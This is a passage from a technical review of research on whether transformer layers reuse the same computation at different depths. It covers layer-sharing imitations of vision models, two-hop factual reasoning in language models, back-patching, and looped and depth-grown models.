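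A shared layer has only as many weights as one ordinary layer, so it couldn't reproduce seven unrelated layers that each used their full capacity. If it imitates seven layers well, either those layers have a lot in common or each does something simple enough to leave room for the others. Raptor can't distinguish between these explanations.

Jacobs and colleagues also connect the hypothesis to Levin complexity, which is the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. If k shared layers reproduce a network exactly, its complexity is at most

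Σⱼ D(Bⱼ) + O(k log L) + log R + O(1)

where D(Bⱼ) is the number of bits needed to describe shared layer j and R is the network's running time. The second term covers the list of how often each layer runs. They take Raptor's success as a sign that vision models are simpler than they look, which is reasonable for a network that a few layers can imitate well. But the bound requires an exact match, and a short description of a network's behaviour doesn't have to follow the division of labour among its layers. The function that adds or doubles is an example.

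Raptor also provides little evidence about whether layers reuse a computation when the layers between them do something different. Each shared layer covers a run of consecutive layers, so the most distant layers that share weights are 1 and 7. If layers 2 and 11 performed the same lookup while those between them did something else, Raptor would assign the two to separate shared layers and never compare them.

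Jacobs and colleagues came closer to testing this in one experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They compared the max-cut phases with random groupings, some of which assigned one shared layer to scattered depths. The max-cut phases often did better by more than one standard deviation. That supports their choice of phases, but the margin is modest. If the random groupings' scores were normally distributed, about one in six would be at least one standard deviation above average.

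### Stochastic depth, overfitting and untrained networks

Part of the resemblance between layers comes from a training technique called stochastic depth, which switches off each layer at random with probability p. Jacobs and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with different values of p, then trained a Raptor model with three shared layers to imitate each one. They excluded the networks with p of 0.7 or more, which had not trained normally. Among the rest, a higher p made the layers' states more alike and Raptor's reconstruction more accurate. It also improved image classification in both the original networks and their imitations.

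Stochastic depth would plausibly have this effect. At p = 0.5, layer 8 receives layer 7's output only half the time, and otherwise receives the output of layer 6 or an earlier layer, so it can't depend on a format that only layer 7 produces. This would encourage a common format across several layers, but not necessarily a common operation. States that change less from layer to layer are also easier to predict, whatever the layers compute.

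Overfitting, by contrast, made a network harder for Raptor to reproduce. Jacobs and colleagues weakened the regularisation of one network so that it eventually began to fit its training images at the expense of new ones. Raptor reconstructed the network's states well until then, but afterwards its match for the class token and its accuracy both fell. Perhaps memorising particular images requires details that differ from layer to layer, which a shared layer cannot capture.

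Raptor reconstructed untrained networks better than trained ones, so its success with trained networks doesn't by itself show that training produces the repeated structure. A layer with random weights may change its input very little or in a simple way, in which case one shared layer can approximate many such layers even though they have learned nothing in common. Residual connections don't fully explain the result, since removing them from an untrained network made reconstruction only slightly less accurate. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of learned reuse unless it is more accurate than the architecture alone would make it.

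### Fusing a phase into one layer

Tomar and colleagues think repetition is too specific an explanation for the similarity between layers, because small but different updates can also make layers similar. If the intermediate steps within a phase don't matter, a single layer should be able to map the phase's first state directly to its last.

The Transformer-Within-Transformer method finds the smallest number of phases for which each phase's first and last states are within a chosen distance of each other. For each phase, it tries every original layer, along with an average of their weights, and starts from the one that comes closest to turning the phase's first state into its last. It then trains the shortened network to match the original at the end of each phase and at the final output.

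The table compares this with Raptor on DINOv2 ViT-B, using Tomar and colleagues' own measurements. WDPruning is an existing method that shortens the network without this search for phases. The layer counts include only layers with their own weights. Raptor repeats its layers for a total of 12 steps, while the others run each layer once.

| Method | ImageNet, 6 layers | ImageNet, 5 layers | ADE20k, 6 layers |
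|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 84.0% | 83.4% | 44.2% |
| Transformer-Within-Transformer | 84.2% | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| WDPruning | 83.5% | 82.4% | – |

The original network scores 84.6% on ImageNet and 47.3% on ADE20k. With six layers, one fused step did as well as several repeated ones and used half the computation. With five layers, repetition scored a point higher and also did better at labelling parts of a scene. The extra rounds of attention probably help move information between patches. WDPruning's score shows that most of the accuracy can be reached without repetition or carefully chosen phases.

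Tomar and colleagues conclude that the repeated steps are not strictly necessary, and the ImageNet results mostly support this. The original layers could still all do the same thing. If seven layers each add 1 to a number, a single layer that adds 7 can replace them, but a single layer can also replace seven that add different amounts. Fusing a phase into one layer therefore works whether or not its layers do the same thing, and the same may be true of imitating the phase with a repeated layer.

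Their formal definition of functional redundancy has a related weakness. Layers a and b count as redundant if

E[d(fₐ(hₐ₋₁), f_b(h_b₋₁))] ≤ ε

for the layer functions fₐ and f_b. Each function receives its own usual input, so the expression compares the states hₐ and h_b rather than the functions.

### Vision transformers with a single layer

Two 2026 studies trained vision transformers that run the same layer at every depth. They tested how much a shared layer can do, which is a slightly different question from what separate layers have learned. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) and the study by Bulat and colleagues both compared these networks with standard ones that ran the same number of steps. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after training from scratch. The small and base models run 12 steps,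 and the large ones run 24.

| Size | Separate layers (Byra) | One layer (Byra) | Separate layers (Bulat) | One layer (Bulat) | One layer, four MLPs (Bulat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 68.1% | 79.9% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| Base | 78.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| Large | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |

In Byra and colleagues' experiments, a single repeated layer nearly matched 12 or 24 separate ones if the stream was wide enough. Widening the small model's stream steadily improved its accuracy, while adding attention heads or repetitions barely helped. Separate layers could also make up for a narrow stream. With 12 steps in total, using two different layers raised the small model's accuracy to 72.9%, four to 76.4% and six to 78.1%.

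Bulat and colleagues found much larger gaps, about six points in the base and large models. The most likely reason is their training recipe, which made the standard models considerably better than Byra and colleagues' but did not do the same for the wider single-layer models. The first study may therefore have found near-equality partly because its standard models could have been trained better.

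Bulat and colleagues closed most of the gap by letting the MLP vary with depth. Their model, reViT, stores several sets of MLP weights and uses a weighted average of them at each step t:

θₜ = Σₑ gₜₑ θₑ

The proportions gₜₑ depend only on depth, and the attention weights are the same at every step. Storing two MLPs instead of one raised the base model's accuracy from 76.4% to 81.9%, and storing four raised it slightly above the standard model's. Distant layers can therefore share all their attention weights with little loss of accuracy, at least in image classification, while the MLPs benefit from some specialisation.

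reViT can also imitate DINOv2, using only the original's final states as targets. With a single MLP and no information about depth, it reached 79.4% on ImageNet, or 94% of the original's accuracy. One layer can thus come fairly close to DINOv2's output, even though DINOv2's own layers are not interchangeable between phases. This is a good reason not to infer shared functions from a successful imitation.

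With several MLPs, each one dominated a single unbroken run of steps. These runs look much like Raptor's phases, though Bulat and colleagues had not specified them. However, the design favours unbroken runs, because a small network calculates the proportions from a single number for depth, and such a network tends to change its output gradually. The order still mattered. With four MLPs, all 23 other ways of assigning them to the learned proportions made the final states less similar to DINOv2's.

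### One set of weights, several jobs

In Byra and colleagues' network, one layer also does different work at different steps. The network receives no step number, and adding one raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. Yet its attention heads located the main object best around the middle of the 12 steps. Accuracy began to rise sharply after about the sixth step and kept improving while the heads became worse at locating the object. Images constructed to activate particular neurons also changed, from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns later.

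The researchers then tested whether the layer uses different parts of its weights at different steps. They split each weight matrix W into its singular components, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and estimated how important each component was at step t from

E|σᵢ uᵢᵀ Gₜ vᵢ|

where Gₜ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to W as used at that step. They removed 60% of the components of the value matrix without retraining. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose the components separately for each step, and about 23% when they removed the same ones throughout. Assigning the choices to the wrong steps also reduced accuracy.

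Many components were important at nearly every step, more than would be expected by chance. The layer therefore seems to combine components that matter throughout with others that matter mainly at certain steps. If a network with fully tied weights can work this way, a shared layer in Raptor could do the same while imitating original layers that differ from one another.

### The missing test on language models

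No one appears to have published an equivalent test on a pretrained language model, which would train a few repeated layers to reproduce all of the model's intermediate states without corrections for individual layers. Several related experiments show why such a test would be useful.

Repeating an existing layer without training works badly. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that keeping only half of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math raised perplexity to about 13,000, and that repeating an intermediate layer raised it further, to 3.7 million. The repetition pushed the residual stream far outside its usual range. This result does not show whether a newly trained layer could do better.

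*Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) describes a version of Google's Gemma converted to use repeated layers, with about 1 billion parameters. After further training on 15 billion tokens, this model outperformed the standard models TinyLlama and Pythia. A converted model can therefore perform well, but the further training may have replaced the original computations with others. Outperforming different models also doesn't show how closely the converted model matches the original Gemma.

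A second version gives each layer its own small correction to the shared weights:

Wₗ = W + Cₗ

If Cₗ can be any matrix, the converted model can match the original exactly, even if the original model's layers have nothing in common. Restricting Cₗ to a low rank makes the test more meaningful, because the correction can change the layer only along a few directions. The smallest rank that preserves the original states would measure how much the layers differ, but only in their existing coordinates.

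*Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) uses a similar decomposition but mixes the corrections differently for each token. Its experiments include a control, a distilled model that simply has fewer layers. Raptor needs a similar control, because without it one can't tell how much of its performance comes from repetition rather than distillation. Other recent methods, such as *UpLoop* (2026) and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), add repeated passes but keep the model's different layers, so they don't test whether fewer would be enough.

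## Questions that need the same lookup twice

A few repeated layers may imitate a network even if its original layers share no function. A more direct test is to give a model a task that requires the same operation twice, such as answering "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" The model must find Bob's boss, say Alice, before it can look up Alice's best friend. If it has to answer immediately, without writing "Alice" first, it must do both lookups in a single pass through the layers, and the second must start after the layer where the first finishes. A model that answers by doing both lookups must therefore be able to look people up at two depths.

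Researchers call these two-hop questions, and call Alice the bridge entity. Not every fact needs two copies. If a model stores Bob's boss in layer 5 and Alice's best friend in layer 20, one copy of each is enough for this question. But suppose Alice's boss is Ben, Ben's best friend is Cara, and Cara's sister is Alice. Each fact can be the first step of a question whose second step is the next fact, and the third fact leads back to the first. To answer all three questions with single copies, the model would have to store each fact in an earlier layer than the next, which is impossible in a loop. It therefore needs a second copy of at least one fact, unless it memorises whole answers.

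### What each strategy costs

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) calculates how much a model would have to store under three strategies. With N people and R relations, such as boss or best friend, each answer names one person and takes log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 people. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 people and 10 relations.

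| What the weights hold | Formula | Bits | New two-hop questions the model can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer separately | N R² log₂ N | about 1,000,000 | None |
| Two copies of one lookup function | 2 N R log₂ N | about 200,000 | Those whose facts have each appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions |
| One lookup function, used twice | N R log₂ N | about 100,000 | Any combination of known facts |

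Memorising every answer takes R/2 times as much storage as keeping two copies, so the advantage of two copies grows with the number of relations. Keeping a single copy would take the least storage, but a standard transformer that answers in one pass can't use this strategy. It can with chain of thought, where the model writes out its intermediate steps, because "Alice" then goes back into the first layer as an input token.

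### What small models learn

To find out which strategy models use, Johnston and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that fully trained transformers can store up to about 2 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, memorising every answer in the example above would take about 500,000 parameters, while storing two copies of the facts would take about 100,000. A model with 200,000 parameters that answered every question could not have memorised the answers one by one.

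The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four further properties, such as a birth city. Every fact appeared in a one-hop question, and training included ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. For each strategy, the researchers used the model's errors to estimate how many bits it had stored, then compared this estimate with the limit of 2 bits per parameter. Storing two copies of the facts fit the results far better than either alternative. When the models used chain of thought, the results suggested that they stored only one copy.

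Without chain of thought, the models could answer new two-hop questions only if training had included other two-hop questions with the same facts in the same positions. A model could learn from a one-hop question that Alice's best friend is Mary and use this as the first step of two-hop questions, but still be unable to use it as the second. This is also what one would expect if the model has two separate stores of facts and fills each only when training requires it.

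The storage estimates are less precise than this agreement suggests. The study's own one-hop models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and deeper models gave less consistent results. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal states could read the bridge entity hardly better than an unrelated relation of the first person, and no better in models that seemed to use two lookups than in those that memorised answers. The study is good evidence that small models store the facts twice, but it doesn't locate the copies or compare how the model reads them.

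Training doesn't always find the two-copy strategy. When each person had 4 relations instead of 17, the models memorised individual two-hop answers and failed on all new questions, though they could have done much better with two lookups. With R relations per person, there are R times as many possible two-hop questions as one-hop questions, but training used only ten times as many. Each two-hop question therefore appeared 10/R times as often as each one-hop question, or 2.5 times as often with 4 relations and 0.6 times with 17. Johnston and colleagues think that the models with 4 relations filled their limited capacity with the more frequent two-hop answers, which left no room to learn the individual facts.

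### The two steps in large models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two steps in six language models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They left out questions that a model could answer from part of the text, since "The spouse of Imagine is" might be enough to suggest Yoko Ono. To check whether a state represented John Lennon, they inserted it into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the state represented.

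When the models answered correctly, the intermediate answer (Lennon) usually became readable at "Imagine" before the final answer (Yoko Ono) became readable at the last token. The average layers were about 8 and 17 in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, and about 27 and 31 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. These averages are approximate because the method missed the intermediate answer in a quarter to a half of the cases, but they suggest that the models carry out the two steps several layers apart. However, the later layers may find Yoko Ono by a different operation from the one the early layers would use if the prompt named Lennon.

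### Feeding late states back to early layers

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second step. They tested this with back-patching, which records the state at one layer, runs the same prompt again, and puts the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same token. The model then continues as usual, so the early layers can process a result that was first computed in a later layer.

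The table covers questions that a model answered wrongly even though it could answer both one-hop questions. It gives the share that the model answered correctly after back-patching at either the last token of the first step ("Imagine" in the example) or the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Layers | Recovered at end of first step | Recovered at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
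| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

The results suggest that late layers lack some of the facts that early layers have, or some of the machinery for retrieving them, since sending a late state back to an early layer should otherwise make little difference. They also suggest that early layers can use at least some late states, which would be difficult if early and late layers used completely different formats.

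These success rates are upper limits, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Real pairs are far from independent, so luck should matter less, but it could still explain some of the recoveries. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help even if the late layers already had everything they needed.

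The locations of the successful patches help separate these explanations. In Llama 2 13B, successful patches at the end of the first step came mostly from low layers, so they probably gave the model another chance to find the bridge entity. Successful patches at the end of the prompt moved states from upper layers to lower ones. They better fit the idea that later layers lack the needed knowledge, though the extra computation could also explain them.

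### Half a lookup in the upper layers

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, give a more detailed account that only partly agrees with Biran and colleagues. They traced how Llama 2 7B answers one-hop questions such as "Mozart's mother is". Layers 7 to 20 mainly retrieve general information about Mozart. Layers 20 to 31 combine it with the relation "mother" to select Maria, so a complete lookup uses much of the model's depth.

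The researchers then gave the model 568 two-hop questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". They compared the scores of the right answer (Leopold), the bridge entity (Maria) and the person who would result from skipping a step (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze). The right answer scored highest in 52% of cases and the bridge entity in 42%. In the failures, the last token received information about the mother at around layer 28. That was too late for the layers that retrieve information about a person, but the last few layers could still link the mother with her spouse. This raised Leopold's score, but it raised Maria's more. In this account, the upper layers contain the second half of the lookup but not the first, which is in lower layers.

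To fix this, Yu and colleagues add an attention sublayer called back attention. After an ordinary pass, the sublayer reads the states of higher layers at all tokens and adds the result to layer 6's input, and the model runs again. Training this sublayer raised accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. On the Mozart question, the sublayer carried information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, where a new lookup could begin.

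The baseline models had received no such training, so some of the gain may come from practice on the task. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems also rose from 21% to 89%, and better access to stored facts doesn't seem enough to explain that increase. In a smaller experiment that is easier to interpret, Yu and colleagues trained models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. One layer used twice did about as well as two separate layers, with 57% of the parameters. This shows that both steps can use the same weights, but not that the layers of the two-layer model had learned the same operation.

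### Facts in the right order

If the only problem is that the second fact is stored in too low a layer, storing it in a higher one should solve it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* using invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts and on examples of two-hop questions about other people. The models could answer new two-hop questions with chain of thought, but all four performed at chance without it.

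The order of the facts can't fully explain such a complete failure. If training put each fact in a random layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. To control the order anyway, the researchers trained the first fact of each pair into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24, freezing the other layers each time. They then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. Its loss on new questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

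Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 did not help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. A model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to start from "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. The internal states for these two roles may differ so much that the second lookup can't use the result of the first. In terms of the definition of functional reuse, the model may have both lookups but lack the translation between them.

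The experiment gave the model little reason to learn that translation, since each bridge entity appeared in only two facts and at most one two-hop training question. The result also depended on how the model had learned the facts. In another test, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on pretraining for the second, such as who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly. It got about 65% of the second facts right when asked about them separately, so it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it could retrieve both facts. It couldn't have memorised those answers, because the people were invented.

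Balesni and colleagues also note that researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku found both two-hop circuits and shortcuts. Cross-layer transcoders can merge the steps of a circuit, so a diagram showing only one step would not rule out a second.

### Why upper layers don't learn the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. About 95% of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, while the rest appeared only on their own. After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, often even when the first had not. They consistently failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

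Unlike Zhang and colleagues' models, Johnston and colleagues' models also failed when a first fact had never appeared as a first step. Zhang and colleagues' models were larger, which may explain the difference. In both studies, though, learning a fact on its own did not make it available for the second step.

Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to what the upper layers do during training. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers need only turn the result into an output. Training therefore does not push the upper layers to store the fact. In support of this, the researchers found that for single facts, a linear map could predict the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5. The same kind of map worked much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had more to compute.

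They then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presenting each fact as internal states instead of tokens. The model became substantially more accurate on the questions it had failed, even though this training included no two-hop questions. This is some of the clearest evidence that a standard transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers, and that this copy must work on internal states. It may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' staged training failed. They trained the upper layers on facts in the right order, but the model always received the bridge entity as a token.

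The same account might explain the partial success with facts from pretraining. Ordinary text may contain many passages where predicting the next word requires identifying which programming language a writer means and then recalling a fact about it. Training on such passages would favor storing a copy of that fact in later layers. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Using the same layers again

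A model that applies the same layers twice shouldn't need a second copy of a fact, because the first pass can send the bridge entity to the layers that already hold it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. In their original setting, accuracy rose to 97% on questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own, and to 84% on questions where both facts had appeared only on their own. With a Llama-style architecture, the figures were 83% and 54%. On natural-language questions built from real facts, accuracy ranged from 62% to 79% across the two architectures.

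Sharing weights also changed the format of the states. In the standard model, the bridge entity's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of almost exactly zero with the state its own token produced at layer 1. With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81, so the upper layers received the result of the first lookup in nearly the same form as an ordinary input. In the standard model, any late copy of the lookup would have to read the entity along different directions from the early one, so directly comparing the two layers' weights could easily miss it.

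Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, reached a similar conclusion with a dataset of the same size and a block of four layers. When applied once, the block failed to combine two facts that had appeared only on their own. A standard model with eight separate layers also failed, although it used as much computation as two passes through the block. It could often identify the bridge entity, but not the final answer. The block succeeded when applied two or more times. It needed about 7,000 rounds of training on the data with two passes, and about 2,000 with four.

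The model first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of facts it had already used in two-hop questions, and only much later learned to combine facts it had not used in such questions. So repeated layers remove the need to store a fact twice, but the model still has to learn to produce the bridge entity in a form its own layers can use.

Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 facts and could follow chains of up to 24 when it used more passes at test time, though too many passes made its answers worse. In an earlier version of the task, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts appeared to solve chains of 80 because they had learned a shortcut. The last few relations in a question were often enough to predict the answer. The researchers removed this shortcut by making each relation a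 one-to-one mapping, so that every starting entity led to a different answer.

The experiments used small models and one type of artificial question, in which each entity and relation had its own token. With ordinary initial weights, some results varied considerably between training runs. More importantly, the success of repeated layers shows that one lookup function is enough when a model can use it twice, but not that separate layers in a standard transformer each learn that function.

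### When the prompt supplies the facts

The experiments so far mostly concern facts stored in a model's weights. When the facts are in the prompt instead, the model may still need to search the text twice. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models the birth years of three people, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of the other three people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

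He tested base models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The models included standard transformers and designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. On a similar one-hop task without unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. On the two-hop task, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, scoring about 50%. A model that found the answer a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would get the same score. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

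A model that can search the text once therefore can't necessarily use the result in a second search. But these training runs were modest and included no instruction tuning or special training on reasoning, so larger or more extensively trained models may do better. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions from facts in the prompt without writing out the steps. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining.

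Small transformers can learn much longer searches if they train on them directly. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) extended the task that induction heads perform to multiple hops in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the last letter, "a", back to the previous "a" and then to the letter after it, "b". The second hop goes from this "b" back to the previous "b" and then to the letter after it, "c".

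Following k hops one at a time would take a number of layers that grows in proportion to k. A technique known as pointer doubling is much faster. Suppose every position i already holds a pointer to the position j hops away, written findʲ(i). If each position reads the pointer stored at the place its own pointer leads to, it learns where 2j hops lead:

find²ʲ(i) = findʲ(findʲ(i))

Each repeat of this step doubles the number of hops, from one to two, four, eight and sixteen. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops. The small transformers they trained came close to this bound. Models with four, five and six layers learned up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, on sequences of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet.

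In this scheme, successive layers apply the same rule to different pointers. If each doubling takes one layer, two layers separate the first and last doublings for 16 hops, so this would be functional reuse in non-adjacent layers. The trained models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers, which is good evidence that the models had learned something similar. But the patterns show where the heads read from, and two heads could still copy the pointers in different ways.

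Pointer doubling works because the prompt contains every link, so all positions can look up their next step at the same time. The question about Bob's boss doesn't mention Alice, so no position can start looking up her best friend until the model has identified her. Facts stored in the weights may therefore need a second copy in a later layer.

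## Models trained to repeat computation across depth

Researchers can rarely be sure that an ordinary model has learned the same operation twice, because they don't know which layers to compare or what a copy would look like. Training models with built-in repetition removes much of this uncertainty. A looped model runs the same layers, with the same weights, several times. A depth-grown model starts shallow and gets deeper during training by copying its middle layers, and each copy then trains separately. Researchers know which layers began as copies and can check how similar they still are after training.

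Copies that end up unrelated would suggest that the model gained little from repeating the same computation. Lasting similarity between copies is harder to interpret, because repetition may have helped the model, or training may have been too short, or exerted too little pressure, to make the copies differ.

### Growing a model from its own layers

Saunshi and colleagues proposed MIDAS, a method for growing a model during training, in 2024. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), Kapl, Angelis and colleagues reproduced MIDAS and added a variant called LIDAS. Both methods first train a model with four layers. They then copy four layers, insert the copies in the middle of the stack, continue training, and repeat until the model reaches full depth. Each copy starts with the same weights as its original and the same running averages that the training algorithm keeps for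 each weight.

The two methods differ in which layers they copy. MIDAS divides the model into blocks of four and copies the block at the middle or just before it. LIDAS copies the four layers around the exact middle, even if they belong to two different blocks. Both methods choose the same layers when the number of blocks is odd, but not when it is even, as in the step from eight layers to twelve. The table gives the order of the layers after that step, numbered as in the eight-layer model.

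| Method | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| LIDAS | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Either way, each copied layer has the same position within its block as the original. Growth starts from a single block of four layers, so every layer in the finished model traces back to one of those four, and layers four apart trace back to the same one.

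If growth takes k stages, stage i lasts

Tᵢ = 170,000 × i / (1 + 2 + … + k)

training steps. Kapl and colleagues' larger model has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, so it needs six stages. The first lasts about 8,100 steps and the sixth about 48,600, and another 30,000 steps follow at full depth. Even the newest copies therefore train separately for about 79,000 of the 200,000 steps. Because the model is shallow for much of its training, growing it takes only about 77% of the usual computation.

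When MIDAS copies a block, the model at first runs that block twice, just as in the experiments that repeated layers of ordinary models. Unlike in those experiments, training then continues, so the rest of the model can adapt to the repetition.

### What remains of the copies

Kapl and colleagues joined all the MLP weights of each four-layer block into one vector and calculated the cosine similarity between these vectors. The blocks of the grown models were still similar at the end of training. In LIDAS, the similarities were symmetrical around the centre of the model. In MIDAS, the middle block resembled earlier blocks more than later ones, as one would expect if growth keeps copying the block just before the middle. In an ordinary model with the same design and training data, all the similarities were close to zero.

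That last result is weaker evidence about ordinary models than it seems, because the comparison pairs neurons by their number, and similar neurons need not have the same number in layers that start from different random weights. Copied layers keep the original numbering, so the measure works for them. Min and Wang's index, which matches neurons before comparing them, found similarities in ordinary models, though mostly between nearby layers.

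The copies, which sit four layers apart, also seem to play matching roles. Kapl and colleagues measured the length of each attention output relative to the residual stream, ‖aₗ‖/‖xₗ‖. In the middle of the grown models, this ratio rises from the first layer of a block to the fourth, then drops and starts rising again in the next block. When they skipped single layers, the second layer of each block mattered most to later computations, apart from the model's earliest layers. The third layer depended directly on almost every layer before it, so they suggest it gathers information. But the skipping results are the largest changes across all examples and token positions, so the dependence may be weaker on a typical token.

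The length of the cycle matches the size of the copied block. Models with 1.7 billion parameters that grew by three layers at a time had a peak every three layers. In smaller models that grew by eight layers at a time, attention outputs aligned best with the stream at every eighth layer. The cycle must come from the growing procedure, since neither the architecture nor the text has a natural period of three or eight layers.

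Exchanging layers is the most direct test of whether their roles match. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers puts each layer where its counterpart, four layers away, had been. These swaps did relatively little harm in the middle of the grown models, while the ordinary model deteriorated quickly as the swapped blocks got larger. Reversing four consecutive layers moves each one by at most three places, so none ends up in a counterpart's position. Reversals harmed the grown models far more than the swaps did, especially when the four layers came from two different blocks. If the grown models tolerated the swaps only because their layers make small updates, they should have tolerated the reversals too. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that layers with separate weights, several layers apart, can fill each other's roles.

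### Growing and looping compared

If the benefit of growing comes from repetition, models whose copied layers stay identical should show similar effects. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues tested this in *From Growing to Looping* (2026) by training looped models of several sizes alongside ordinary and grown ones. They examined two of the larger looped models in detail. One runs four layers six times. The other has four unshared layers at each end and a four-layer block between them that runs four times.

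Both looped models had the same four-layer cycle in their attention contributions as LIDAS. The cycle is almost inevitable in a looped model because the same weights repeat every four layers. LIDAS is more informative because training could have removed the cycle. All three models also relied more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. On a task that requires tracking variables' values, the ordinary model's answers would have been nearly at their best if read out at layer 18 of 24, while the other models' answers kept improving in later layers.

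The table compares the larger models. "Stored facts" is the average score on questions a model must answer without a supporting text. "Reasoning primitives" is the average accuracy on five small multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score 16% on average. Each task involves either continuing a repeated sequence of words or working out a variable's value from assignments such as "a=3, c=a".

| Model | Separate layers | Layers run | Stored facts | Mathematics word problems | Reasoning primitives |
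|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| MIDAS | 24 | 24 | 18.4 | 15.9% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Loop between unshared layers | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 4 | 4 | 10.4 | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| 4 layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 15.1 | 3.4% | 33.8% |

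Four layers run once scored about as well as guessing, but the same four layers run six times nearly matched 24 separate layers. These tasks evidently don't need 24 different operations. But an ordinary 12-layer model also did as well as the 24-layer one, so extra depth may not help on these tasks unless the model is trained to use it.

Every looped model scored lower on stored knowledge than the full ordinary model, which makes sense because it had fewer weights to store facts in. But running 12 layers twice also led to a lower score than running 12 layers once, and the number of weights can't explain that difference because it is the same in both models. The looped version was also slightly worse at predicting text, although it did twice as much computation. Looping only the middle layers recovered most of the lost knowledge, perhaps because the first and last layers have specialised functions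 that sharing weights disrupts.

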